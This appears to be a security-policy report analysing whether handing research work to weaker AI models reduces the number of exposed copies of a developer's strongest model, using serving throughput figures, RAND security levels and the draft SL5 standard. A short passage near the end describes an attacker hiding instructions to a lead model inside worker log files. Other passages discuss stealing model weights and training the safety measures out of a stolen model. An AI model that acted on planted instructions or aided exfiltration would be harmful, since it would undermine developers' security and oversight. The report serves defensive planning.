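# Using weaker models as the research workforce to limit copies of the strongest AI model

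## The proposal and the problem it addresses

Delegating AI research to weaker models means running only a few copies of a developer's most capable model, to plan the work and judge the results, and giving most of the coding, searching and testing to smaller, cheaper models. Companies already divide work this way to save money, but a developer could also do it for security. Someone might steal the strongest model from any machine that holds it, and a developer that needs fewer running copies can keep them in fewer places and guard those places better. Research would probably be slower, because weaker models make more mistakes and can't do some tasks.

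### What a thief gets

Training an AI model adjusts a very large set of numbers, called its weights, until the model performs well. The weights then stay fixed, and running the model means calculating with them. RAND, an American policy research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of the leading models already filled terabytes of storage.

Whoever holds the weights can run the model without its developer. According to RAND, a thief would otherwise need only chips to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the calculation, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Both cost little compared with training. RAND put the cost of running a leading model in 2024 at under $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), and cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4. At that rate, $78 million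 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

Customers normally use a strong model through a paid interface, which leaves the weights on the developer's machines. Criminals can misuse that access, but the developer sees their requests, can refuse them and can close the account. A thief who runs the model privately avoids these controls, and the developer cannot recall the stolen copy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new holder can train the safety measures out of the model, use it to automate their own AI research, or misuse it on a large scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such a holder also faces none of the legal, commercial and reputational pressure that restrains a legitimate company.

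A paid interface still allows a slower kind of copying, in which an outsider sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Running fewer copies of the weights does nothing to stop this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) treats it as a separate problem with its own defences, chiefly limits on how much each customer can extract.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, pointing to models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The worry is about well-funded attackers, and research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated ones.

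### Why an unreleased model still runs widely

A developer could avoid much of the exposure of its strongest model's weights by not selling the model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in chip memory, explains that serving customers spreads a model's weights across rented chips, shared data centres and distant regions. But the developer would still want to use the model internally, and the most valuable use is building the next model.

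*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper describes two incentives for doing this. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labour, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to the company when used internally than when sold. Keeping its best model to itself also lets a company stop competitors from using it. Delaney and colleagues likewise expect companies to grow more reluctant to release models that significantly speed up AI research.

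Part of this has already happened. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it, and then gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reported that Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a March poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI model. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, and such self-estimates deserve caution, but staff who believe even half the estimated gain will want to use the model for everything.

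Withholding a model from the public therefore reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Delaney and colleagues judge that outsiders would find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder, but they expect it to be a more attractive target as the gap between internal and public models widens. The remaining exposure comes from the research workload, which weaker models could take over.

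### Agents, loaded copies and stored copies

People speak loosely of "copies" of a model, and the word covers three different things.

An agent instance is one running conversation or task. A developer may run thousands at once, each with its own instructions, history and temporary working data on the chips, but no weights of its own.

A loaded weight copy is one complete set of a model's weights in the memory of a group of chips. The strongest models are too large for a single chip, so the operator splits the weights across the group. One loaded copy serves many agent instances at once by processing their requests in batches, and the operator loads another copy onto a second group of chips when the first can no longer keep up. The number of loaded copies depends on how much text the agents need the model to read and write, and only indirectly on the number of agents. For example, an agent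 barely uses the model while it waits three hours for a training run to finish.

Developers store a copy of a model's weights as a file to load onto chips, and usually also keep backups and snapshots from earlier in training. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic's snapshots of Mythos Preview included "helpful only" versions without the usual safeguards, which a thief might well prefer. Delegation leaves most of these files in place, but it can remove some indirectly, since a data centre that no longer runs the strongest model no longer needs a local file to load it from.

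A headline such as "a thousand copies of the model worked on the problem" nearly always refers to agent instances. The risk of theft depends on the number of loaded and stored copies of the weights, and on how many buildings, networks and employees are close to them.

### Models made from other models

The weaker models would mostly be derived models, which are smaller, cheaper models that a developer makes from its strongest one. The usual method is distillation, in which the developer collects the strong model's answers to a large number of prompts (and, where possible, the reasoning that led to them) and trains the smaller model on these prompts and answers. The strong model can also grade the smaller model's attempts during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. LawAI, a legal think tank, describes both methods as common practice.

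A derived model has its own, smaller set of weights. It runs on fewer chips, and a thief who takes it gets a weaker model. But it inherits some of the strong model's ability, and the better it is at research, the more it is worth stealing. The strongest model must also produce or grade the derived model's training examples before any delegation can start.

Developers sell families of models at different sizes and prices. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 as Sol, Terra and Luna, and Anthropic sells Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. *How cheap models changed multi-agent economics*, from Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, gives Luna's price as $1 per million input tokens and calls it a natural model for carrying out delegated work. Developers seldom disclose whether they distilled a small model from its larger sibling, so experiments that pair two members of a family are a stand-in, probably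 a fair one, for a workforce derived from the strongest model.

### One task, divided four ways

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same amount of computing if the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, fell earlier in training. To test this, someone has to find where the code sets the learning rate, find out what earlier experiments showed, write the change, and check that nothing else breaks. Someone then has to launch eight small training runs, four with the old recipe and four with the new, each from a different random start, and restart any that crash. Finally, someone has to judge whether the difference between the recipes is larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

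Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering, which covers writing code and running the infrastructure, and research, which covers choosing experiments and interpreting them. By that division, most of this task is engineering and the final judgement is research. Anthropic found that its models were at least as good as skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but much weaker at choosing goals. Because the comparison was with people, it does not show that a smaller model could execute the experiment as well as the strongest one. It does suggest using the strongest model's time for research.

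**A strong lead with weak workers.** The strongest model breaks the task into short briefs. One worker searches the old experiments, another writes the code change and its tests, and a third launches the runs and watches them. The lead reads the results and, if it notices, say, that two of the eight runs used a different batch size, orders those two again. Then it decides whether the new recipe is better. The lead writes perhaps a few pages and never sees the thousands of lines of logs, but a careless brief can waste all eight runs. Arize calls this pattern orchestrator-executor, and observes that the lead's decisions shape everything the workers do, though it may use a minority of the tokens.

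**A weak worker with a strong adviser.** The weaker model does the whole task and consults the strongest model when it meets a decision it cannot settle. For example, it might ask how many runs it needs, and ask again when one run gives a wildly different result. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), which introduced a tool for this purpose, reported that the adviser's plan typically takes 400 to 700 tokens. The adviser must also read the context before it writes the plan, so the design saves less of the strongest model's reading than of its writing. The design also relies on the worker to recognize when it needs help, and a weak model that mistakes random scatter for an improvement has no reason to ask.

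One option is for weaker models to do all the work, including the analysis, and for the strongest model to review the finished code, settings and results before anyone acts on them. It can reject the conclusion or ask for more runs. By then the experiments have already used their computing time, so a mistake in the design means running them all again. Anthropic already uses an automated Claude reviewer to check proposed changes to its code. A retrospective analysis found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. That is a respectable share, since Anthropic's own engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the rest.

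In one arrangement, the weaker models only read. They search the codebase, old experiment logs and published papers, and return short notes on, for example, where the learning rate is set or who has tried something similar. The strongest model writes the code change, launches the runs and interprets the results. This spares it much of the reading, which in a large codebase can account for most of the tokens. The danger is that the weaker models leave out something important. If they miss an earlier experiment that tested the same idea, the strongest model will repeat it.

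### A cost measure that might serve as a security measure

The public arguments for these designs are mainly about cost and speed. Anthropic promoted its adviser as a way to get close to the larger model's performance at a fraction of the price, and Arize makes the same argument for pairing a strong lead model with cheap worker models. No prominent developer or author seems to have publicly proposed dividing work this way to reduce the number of copies of the strongest model's weights, though a less visible proposal may well exist.

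Related ideas have been public for months. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for keeping out the most capable state attackers, would isolate the systems that touch protected weights and let AI-run experiments execute elsewhere. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Researchers would have to use older models during that period, so they would temporarily have a weaker AI workforce. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed the wait to slow AI development, not to prevent theft. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which Lifland (2026) welcomed as practice in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

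Anthropic has also shown that a developer will sometimes accept delays for security. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, primarily to improve its alignment and the protection of its weights.

Whether a weaker workforce would be a good use of lost time depends on two questions. One is how much it would slow research. Weaker models fail more often, need checking, and may be unable to do some of the research, but a developer can run many more of them on the same chips.

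The other question is whether the number of exposed copies falls enough to matter. Suppose the research workload needs fifty loaded copies of the strongest model, and that after delegation the model still does a fifth of its original work, a fraction called the frontier share. Ten copies would remain, and a thief needs to steal only one. Going from fifty to ten could still help a great deal if it lets the developer move all the remaining copies into one well-guarded building. If all fifty were already in that building, the gain is much smaller. The two questions are also in tension, because each extra check by the strongest model catches some mistakes but gives its remaining copies more work.

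## Calculating how many copies the research workload needs

A developer can estimate how many loaded copies of its strongest model the research workload needs by dividing the total text its agents produce per second by the text one loaded copy can produce per second. The output of one copy depends on how operators run large models.

### How one loaded copy serves thousands of agents

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) fills about 500 gigabytes if the operator stores each one in half a byte. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how fast one such model, the Chinese Kimi K2.6, would run on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips with 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. The weights take up less than 4% of that memory. Much of the rest can hold the cache, which stores intermediate results for every conversation in progress so the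 chips don't have to recalculate the whole conversation for each new token.

Answering a request takes two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and fill the cache. In decode, they write the answer one token at a time, fetching the weights from memory again for each token. The weights are the same for every request, so the operator batches many requests together to share the time spent fetching them. Epoch AI's idealised estimate is that the rack needs about 0.87 seconds to write a 1,000-token answer to one request, and about 1.27 seconds to write 800 such answers at once. Beyond roughly 870 requests, calculation becomes the bottleneck and a larger batch only makes each request take longer. Epoch AI found that real racks are slower than this, but they gain from batching for the same reason.

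Larger batches slow down each conversation. In one test in *InferenceX Articles*, by the AI chip research firm SemiAnalysis, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. A developer that wants its agents to generate text ten times faster may need about thirty times as many chips to produce the same amount of text.

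Processing long prompts also delays the answers that the same chips are writing. *Prorsa* (2026), a paper on serving agents during training, measured up to 26% idle time on chips that did both jobs for one large model. According to SemiAnalysis, the most prominent large-scale services now use separate groups of chips for prefill (processing prompts) and decode (writing answers). Each group must hold a complete set of the weights (*ExpertPlex*, 2026), so one serving unit contains at least two loaded copies of the model. It often contains more, since a decode group may need several prefill groups to keep it busy. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, describe a set-up with four to twelve prefill groups for each decode group.

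The operator also chooses how many chips to spread each copy over. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. Spreading the experts over more chips means each chip holds fewer of them, and can raise the output per chip. A single copy may occupy eight chips or more than a hundred, and the same workload needs fewer copies when each one runs on more chips.

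### The formula

The agents together write a certain number of tokens per second, and each copy can supply a certain number. Dividing one by the other gives the number of copies:

copies = (agents × tokens per second each) ÷ (tokens per second per copy), rounded up

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that 10,000 agents each write 50 tokens per second and that one copy can write 20,000. Together the agents write 500,000 tokens per second, which takes 25 copies. If the developer delegates work until the strongest model has a frontier share of one third, that model has to write about 167,000 tokens per second. This works out to 8.3 copies, so the developer needs 9.

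Only the total matters, so a hundred thousand agents that each average 5 tokens per second, waiting time included, also need 25 copies.

Rounding up to whole copies hardly matters at this scale, but it does for small workloads. A hundred agents at 50 tokens per second would use a quarter of one copy, but the developer would still have to load a whole copy, or two if it separates prefill from decode. Delegation cannot reduce the number further unless the developer stops using the strongest model altogether.

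The rule that only the total matters is weaker for very long conversations, because every agent's cache takes up memory. Epoch AI puts the cache for 8,000 tokens of Kimi K2.6 at 280 megabytes. In SemiAnalysis's recordings of coding agents, the median prompt is 140,000 tokens, which would need almost 5 gigabytes of cache at the same rate. Ten thousand such agents would need about 49 terabytes, nearly four racks' worth of memory, however slowly they generated text. Operators reduce the problem by moving some of the cache to cheaper memory outside the chips. The serving set-up in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models from Nvidia, has 240 gibibytes of such memory for each prefill chip.

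The same report describes a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super that fits on a single chip, so a test system of eleven chips held eleven complete copies, seven for prefill and four for decode. This suggests that a developer who delegates work to weaker models will probably have more copies of model weights loaded in total than before, mostly of the weaker models.

### Published numbers in place of invented ones

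OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives enough data about one large research run to fill in the formula's numerator. It describes how agents running on an unreleased model solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once. The effort took about 88 hours and used roughly 130 billion output tokens. That averages about 410,000 tokens per second, or 41 per agent, which is close to the invented figure of 50.

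OpenAI has not said how many copies of the model this took, or how large the model is. The best evidence for the formula's denominator comes from open models, whose operators publish their throughput.

The fullest disclosure, and one of the oldest, comes from DeepSeek, which published statistics for 24 hours of its service in February 2025, when it was serving two related models, V3 and R1. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the statistics. Each prefill unit used 4 eight-chip servers and each decode unit used 18. A server processed about 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill (including text already in its cache) or wrote about 14,800 output tokens per second in decode. Over the day the service took in 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion.

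By these figures, reading 608 billion tokens a day keeps about 95 servers busy, or 24 prefill units. Writing 168 billion takes about 131 servers, or a little over 7 decode units. The total, about 227 servers, is almost exactly the average of 226.75 that DeepSeek reported, so the reconstruction is probably right. DeepSeek was therefore running about 31 loaded copies on average, divided between the two models. Together they wrote 1.9 million tokens per second, or around 62,000 per copy. That is three times the invented figure, although each user got only 20 to 22 tokens per second.

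About three-quarters of those copies were used for prefill, which is the processing of input tokens. The formula counts only written tokens, which works as long as the ratio of reading to writing stays the same, but delegation can change that ratio. When the strongest model reviews finished work or advises a weaker model, it reads a lot and writes little, so it may write a tiny share of the tokens and still need most of its prefill copies. The frontier share should therefore be measured in the strongest model's chip time.

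Others have achieved throughput comparable to DeepSeek's with different software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100* (2025) reports that an open-source team reached 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per server with 2,000-token prompts.

SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* gives May 2026 results for newer hardware and a larger model. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Nvidia's GB300 racks, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. SemiAnalysis counts input and output tokens together, so one ninth of its totals is output. The table converts these totals into output per rack, then into the number of racks needed to match the combined writing speed of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents.

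| Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second per chip | Output tokens per second per rack | Racks for 410,000 output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10,608 | about 84,900 | 5 |
| 27 | 6,182 | about 49,500 | 9 |
| 36 | 2,036 | about 16,300 | 26 |
| 50 | 941 | about 7,500 | 55 |

OpenAI's agents run at 41 tokens per second, which falls between the last two rows. SemiAnalysis considers its figure for 50 tokens per second rough because it had few measurements at that speed. The tests also left out speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total throughput by 1.6 to 2 times.

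Tests that replay real agent sessions give much better results. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reports that a GB300 rack can serve 57.5 agents per chip on a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf, or about 4,100 per rack. Ten thousand agents would fit on three racks. According to NVIDIA, the benchmark alternates the model's reasoning with tool use and counts how many coding agents a system can support at set speeds. Each new request from an agent mostly repeats the conversation so far, so the chips can take most of it from the cache. In SemiAnalysis's recordings, 99.2% of the median prompt could in theory come from the cache.

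Running 10,000 agents on an open model of this size therefore takes between three and a few dozen racks. The lower part of that range looks more likely for research agents, since their work resembles the replayed sessions more than the fixed prompts. A leading developer's unreleased model may be several times larger, which would require more racks.

One rack can hold several copies, though. In the SemiAnalysis test with the highest output, 24 chips did prefill in groups of eight and another eight chips did decode, so 32 chips held four complete copies. Together they produced about 39,000 tokens per second, or roughly 10,000 per copy, at only 13 tokens per second per user. Matching the output of OpenAI's run this way would take 44 copies, which would fit in five racks. The invented figure of 20,000 tokens per second per copy lies between this result and DeepSeek's, so 25 copies is a plausible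 answer for a run of that size. But the operator could double or halve that number by rearranging the chips, without changing the research.

### Copies that delegation leaves in place

If the developer also sells its strongest model, research agents are only a minor reason to load copies of it. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in October 2025 that GPT-5 produced around 19 trillion tokens a day. At 20,000 tokens per second per copy, that would take about 11,000 copies, and removing 16 from the research workload would barely change the total. Delegating research to weaker models can only matter much if the developer keeps the strongest model to itself or sells it to very few customers.

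An unreleased model still has several other uses. The largest may be reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a huge number of tasks. These attempts need separate serving chips, which in *Prorsa*'s design include separate prefill and decode groups, each with a copy of the weights. Weaker models cannot make the attempts instead, because the strong model has to learn from its own. The chips for the main training run also hold the weights.

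Evaluations and interpretability work also need the strongest model. A safety team that wants to know whether the new model will deceive its users has to test that model, and researchers who study its internal calculations need access to its weights. Distilling it into the weaker models that do the research also requires running it. The developer needs spare copies as well, so that work can continue when a server rack fails.

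Delegating research to weaker models also leaves most stored copies in place, including backups. DeepSeek's *open infra index* lists saving and reloading checkpoints, the snapshots that let a crashed training run resume, among the jobs of its shared file system. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort days after it began training the model and switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through, so it handled at least two versions of the weights within a week. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become rarer. Delegation doesn't remove those copies either.

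Together these copies set a minimum for the total, however much research is delegated. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training, reinforcement learning, evaluations, interpretability and spares need 12 loaded copies. Delegation then reduces the total from 25 + 12 = 37 copies to 9 + 12 = 21. The number of copies used for research falls by 64%, but the total falls by only 43%.

The floor could be much higher than that. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very rapid AI progress, projects that in late 2027 a leading company will spend 6% of its computing power on running research agents and 20% on generating synthetic training data. If the strongest model generated all of that data, and used chips as efficiently for that as for research, a developer with 25 copies doing research would need about 83 more to generate data. Cutting the research copies from 25 to 9 would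 then reduce the combined total by only 15%. A forecast for a scenario is weak evidence, and a developer could generate some of the data with weaker models. Still, anyone proposing delegation as a security measure should first ask what share of the developer's loaded copies run research agents.

### Why the number tends to climb back

Delegation frees chips, and the developer will want to use them. Suppose it goes from 25 copies of the strongest model to 9 and finds that a few strong leads with many weaker workers are productive. If it then triples the number of leads, the strongest model again writes 500,000 tokens per second and needs 25 copies. When the strongest model writes a third of the tokens, delegation saves copies only while the total amount of research grows less than threefold.

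Delegation makes each lead more valuable, which gives a company racing to build the next model a strong incentive to run more leads. A lead that wrote all its own code might finish one experiment in a day, while the same lead with twenty workers might oversee ten. If the company added leads until it ran as many copies of the strongest model as before, it would get several times as much research from them, but a thief would have just as many copies to target.

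Developers already reassign spare capacity this way. DeepSeek cut its serving capacity at night, when few customers were active, and used the chips for research and training. After OpenAI's agents solved a related problem about fluids, the company moved agents from the other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing about 3.4-fold, so freed chips are unlikely to stand idle.

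Better hardware and software do not solve the problem either. Shan and colleagues found that software changes alone raised one type of chip's output per unit of electricity by about 1.7 times in six weeks. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports 5.4 times the performance per megawatt on Nvidia's next generation of racks for an older DeepSeek model. If the amount of research stayed fixed, gains like these would cut the number of copies faster than delegation could. But with demand growing at anything like Epoch AI's rate, they mostly let the developer do more research.

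To keep the number low, a developer therefore needs a rule that limits it. The simplest rule would cap the number of loaded copies, say at nine, and make everyone share them. At 20,000 tokens per second each, nine copies write about 15.6 billion tokens a day. A project the size of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would take more than eight days on them instead of under four, and nobody else could use the model in the meantime. Someone would have to decide which projects get the copies, and researchers would push to raise the limit whenever a competitor seemed to be gaining. But each improvement in serving software would let the same nine copies do more work, so the limit would slow research less over time.

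Since an operator can reconfigure a rack to hold one copy or eight, a limit on racks may be easier to enforce than a limit on copies. The developer would specify which racks may hold the strongest model's weights and keep the weights off all other machines.

Exempting evaluations from the limit to avoid rationing safety testing would create a loophole. OpenAI describes the effort that produced the Navier–Stokes proof as an evaluation of its new model on open problems, so a rule that exempted evaluations would have allowed the 10,000 agents used in that effort.

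## What fewer copies would protect against

A rule that limits copies or racks slows research, so it has to make theft harder by enough to justify the delay. Whether it does depends on the method of theft. Each extra backup is another copy the developer could lose track of, but a bribed engineer can reach the weights however many copies the developer runs.

### Stray copies and people with access

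RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to attack a developer and get closer to its weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. One is to find an extra, less secure copy. The security team guards the main copy well, but a backup, a leftover training checkpoint or a researcher's temporary copy sits somewhere with weaker protection, sometimes because nobody remembers it. RAND's examples come from outside AI. A thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held personal data on 17.5 million people. Attackers got into Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment. A Heathrow Airport employee dropped a USB stick in the street with the airport's confidential security plans on it.

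RAND groups its recommendations into five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. At SL2, aimed at professional hackers making a moderate effort, RAND recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on that. At SL3, aimed at criminal groups and insiders, researchers can no longer make copies for themselves, and each new copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND also suggests that at this level at most 50 people work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and that only 20 be able to make copies.

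RAND's advice concerns where the weights are stored and who can access them. RAND doesn't ask developers to run fewer loaded copies, and it expects a production service at SL5 to need many, each sealed inside a tamper-proof device of a kind that did not exist in 2024. By this reasoning, ten copies in one guarded rack are a single place to defend, and a forgotten checkpoint on a file server is another. Delegating research to weaker models therefore helps much more when it removes all the weights from a place than when it only reduces the number of copies there.

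The number of copies also has little bearing on the risk of bribery. Experts surveyed by RAND estimated that, against an average technology company with basic security, the most capable states would have a chance above 80% of succeeding by bribing or recruiting an insider, and criminal groups 60 to 80%. Success here means real progress towards the weights, not necessarily the whole theft. Those odds depend on how many people have access and how well the company vets them. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

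### The layout of the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues have since worked out what SL5 might look like in practice. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to carry out the attack. Their main intended user is a developer close to fully automating AI research. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

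The outermost boundary is a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. It can cover several sites, including offices, if encrypted links join them. Every site must meet rules adapted from those for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. The rooms have no wireless devices and, unless safety codes require them, no windows. Visitors enter through interlocking doors, and two cleared people must be present at all times.

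This network contains the weight enclaves, isolated areas for every system that needs direct access to the weights of a covered model. A model is covered if it passes a capability threshold set by the developer. Training, inference (running the finished model), fine-tuning and the study of the model's internals happen in the enclaves. Each enclave must fit in one building. A developer can have enclaves at several sites but cannot connect them directly by network. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there.

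Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave per second, so even a thief who secretly controlled every computer inside could not send the weights out any faster. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen a limit, since it should depend on the model's size and on the attacker.

Experiments written and launched by AI models run outside the enclaves, in confined machines on the wider network. This keeps code that humans have not fully reviewed away from the weights.

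For a team with a strong lead and weak workers, it is fairly clear which models belong in an enclave. The lead runs there because inference needs the weights. The workers and their experiments run on the wider network, where the draft places lower-risk models. In the earlier learning-rate example, the lead would send out a brief asking for eight training runs. Workers outside would write the change, launch the runs and send back the results for the lead to judge. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this arrangement as one way to save outbound bandwidth, with less capable models implementing high-level experiment plans sent out to them.

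The hardware limit applies only to outgoing data, so the lead can read any number of logs and code changes, which suits a model whose main job is review. But an attacker who controls a worker could hide instructions to the lead in a log file. Thiergart and colleagues require screening for such content in data that enters from outside, though they say nobody yet knows how to detect it reliably when the attacker is skilled. They don't discuss how the lead should treat reports from its own workers.

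### What the arithmetic shows

The simplest case for running fewer copies treats each one as a separate chance for the thief. If every copy has the same small probability *p* of compromise, and the compromises are independent, the chance that the thief gets at least one of *n* copies is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each copy has an independent 0.5% chance of being stolen over some period, the chance of at least one theft is 39% with 100 copies and 15% with 33. Cutting the number of copies by two-thirds therefore cuts the risk by more than half.

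Real copies are not independent, however. They run the same serving software on the same type of chip, and the same administrators look after them. Suppose there is also a probability *s* that a thief exploits a flaw common to all of them. The chance of theft becomes

1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *s* is 10%, the figures rise to 45% for 100 copies and 24% for 33. All of these probabilities are invented, so it's useful to see how the result changes with other values.

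| Chance of compromise per copy | Chance of a shared flaw | 100 copies | 33 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | none | 5% | 2% |
| 0.05% | 10% | 14% | 11% |
| 0.5% | none | 39% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 45% | 24% |
| 5% | none | 99% | 82% |
| 5% | 10% | 99% | 83% |

Cutting copies helps most in the middle rows. A careless developer will probably lose the weights either way. For a careful one, most of the risk comes from the shared flaw, which removing copies does not address. Developers whose main worry is a top-priority state operation are probably in the second row, if they have done everything else well.

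The other copies of the strongest model weaken the effect further. With them included, the total in the earlier example falls from 37 copies to 21. If each copy has a 0.5% chance of being stolen, and there is a 10% chance of theft through a flaw that all copies share, the overall chance of theft falls from 25% to 19%.

These figures probably still overstate the benefit of having fewer copies. If all copies share one software stack and one staff, a method that works on one copy works on all of them, and the thief needs to reach only one, so the number of copies hardly matters. It makes more sense to let *n* stand for separate sites, each with its own doors, technicians and local network. If each site has a 5% chance of compromise, the chance that at least one is compromised is 14% with three sites and 5% with one. Including the 10% chance of a shared flaw raises these figures to 23% and 15%.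 A developer that goes from 100 copies to 33 but spreads them over the same three buildings gets almost none of this improvement.

Fixing shared flaws takes different work from reducing the number of copies. RAND recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. If a thief has a one-in-three chance of beating each layer, the chance of getting through is 11% with two layers and about 1% with four. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same idea to the links between sites, where traffic must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers. Independence is hard to achieve, since one corrupt administrator may be able to switch off several layers. Still, a developer with limited time for security would probably gain more from adding two layers than from removing two-thirds of its copies.

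### One building with a narrow exit

A better argument for delegation is that a small enough number of copies can all go in one heavily protected building. The developer then has one perimeter to guard and one group of technicians to vet, and does not have to carry new versions of the weights between sites on physical media. It can also afford protection that would be too expensive to install at every site. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, propose putting each rack that processes a covered model in a shielded enclosure, so that nobody can pick up secrets from its electromagnetic emissions.

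In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), RAND is more optimistic about the narrower task of building a centre that only runs finished models, which it thinks stakeholders could do now with proven technology. Its design divides the system into isolated parts, uses data diodes (devices that let data pass in one direction only) and relies on mathematical proof to check critical components. Operators have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

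A centre that froze its software would miss efficiency gains like those Shan and colleagues measured. This would waste far fewer chips with nine copies than with 25 or 100, so delegation makes such a centre easier to afford.

Delegation may not be needed to fit the copies into one building. Serving tests on open models suggest that 44 copies could fit in five racks, so a single research effort the size of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would fit in one room with or without delegation. A developer running fifty such efforts at once would need about 250 racks, or about 83 with a frontier share of one third, and even 250 would fit in a large data centre. The site that trains the model already holds its weights and needs strong protection, so running the research copies there too may be cheapest. Delegation would then free more of that site's chips for training.

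Keeping fewer copies would also reduce the number of people with access to the weights by less than one might hope. Researchers who only send requests to the model and read its answers don't need that access. People who train the model, study its internals or maintain its hardware do, and most of them would keep it after research moved to weaker models. Those who lost access would mainly be technicians and guards at the sites that close.

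#### How fewer tokens tighten the limit

The limit on outbound data is where delegation could make the largest difference. For an enclave that can send out at most *R* gigabytes per month, a thief inside needs at least

months to remove the weights = size of the weights ÷ *R*

The developer wants *R* as low as possible, but *R* has to leave room for the model's legitimate output. RAND's 2024 examples assumed modest output. For SL3, RAND suggested that researchers could run any code on the weights if less than 1% of the weights' size left per year. One of its example interfaces allowed 400 kilobytes per hour, on the reasoning that a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second. For SL4, the example limit was 5% per year across all connections. For the isolated networks at SL5, it was 50 gigabytes per month, with several people approving each extraction.

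AI agents write much more than people can read. A token takes up around four bytes as plain text, so the agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run wrote roughly 520 gigabytes in total. That is about as much as 130,000 people could read at RAND's rate, and slightly more than the 500 gigabytes of a trillion-parameter model's weights. If all that text had to leave an enclave, the limit on outgoing data would have to be so high that a thief could take such a model in under four days. Compressing the text fourfold would lengthen the theft to two weeks.

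Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and that a developer needs other controls if they aren't. They suggest removing the model's private reasoning from its answers before the answers leave, combining results, and sending out plans instead of finished work.

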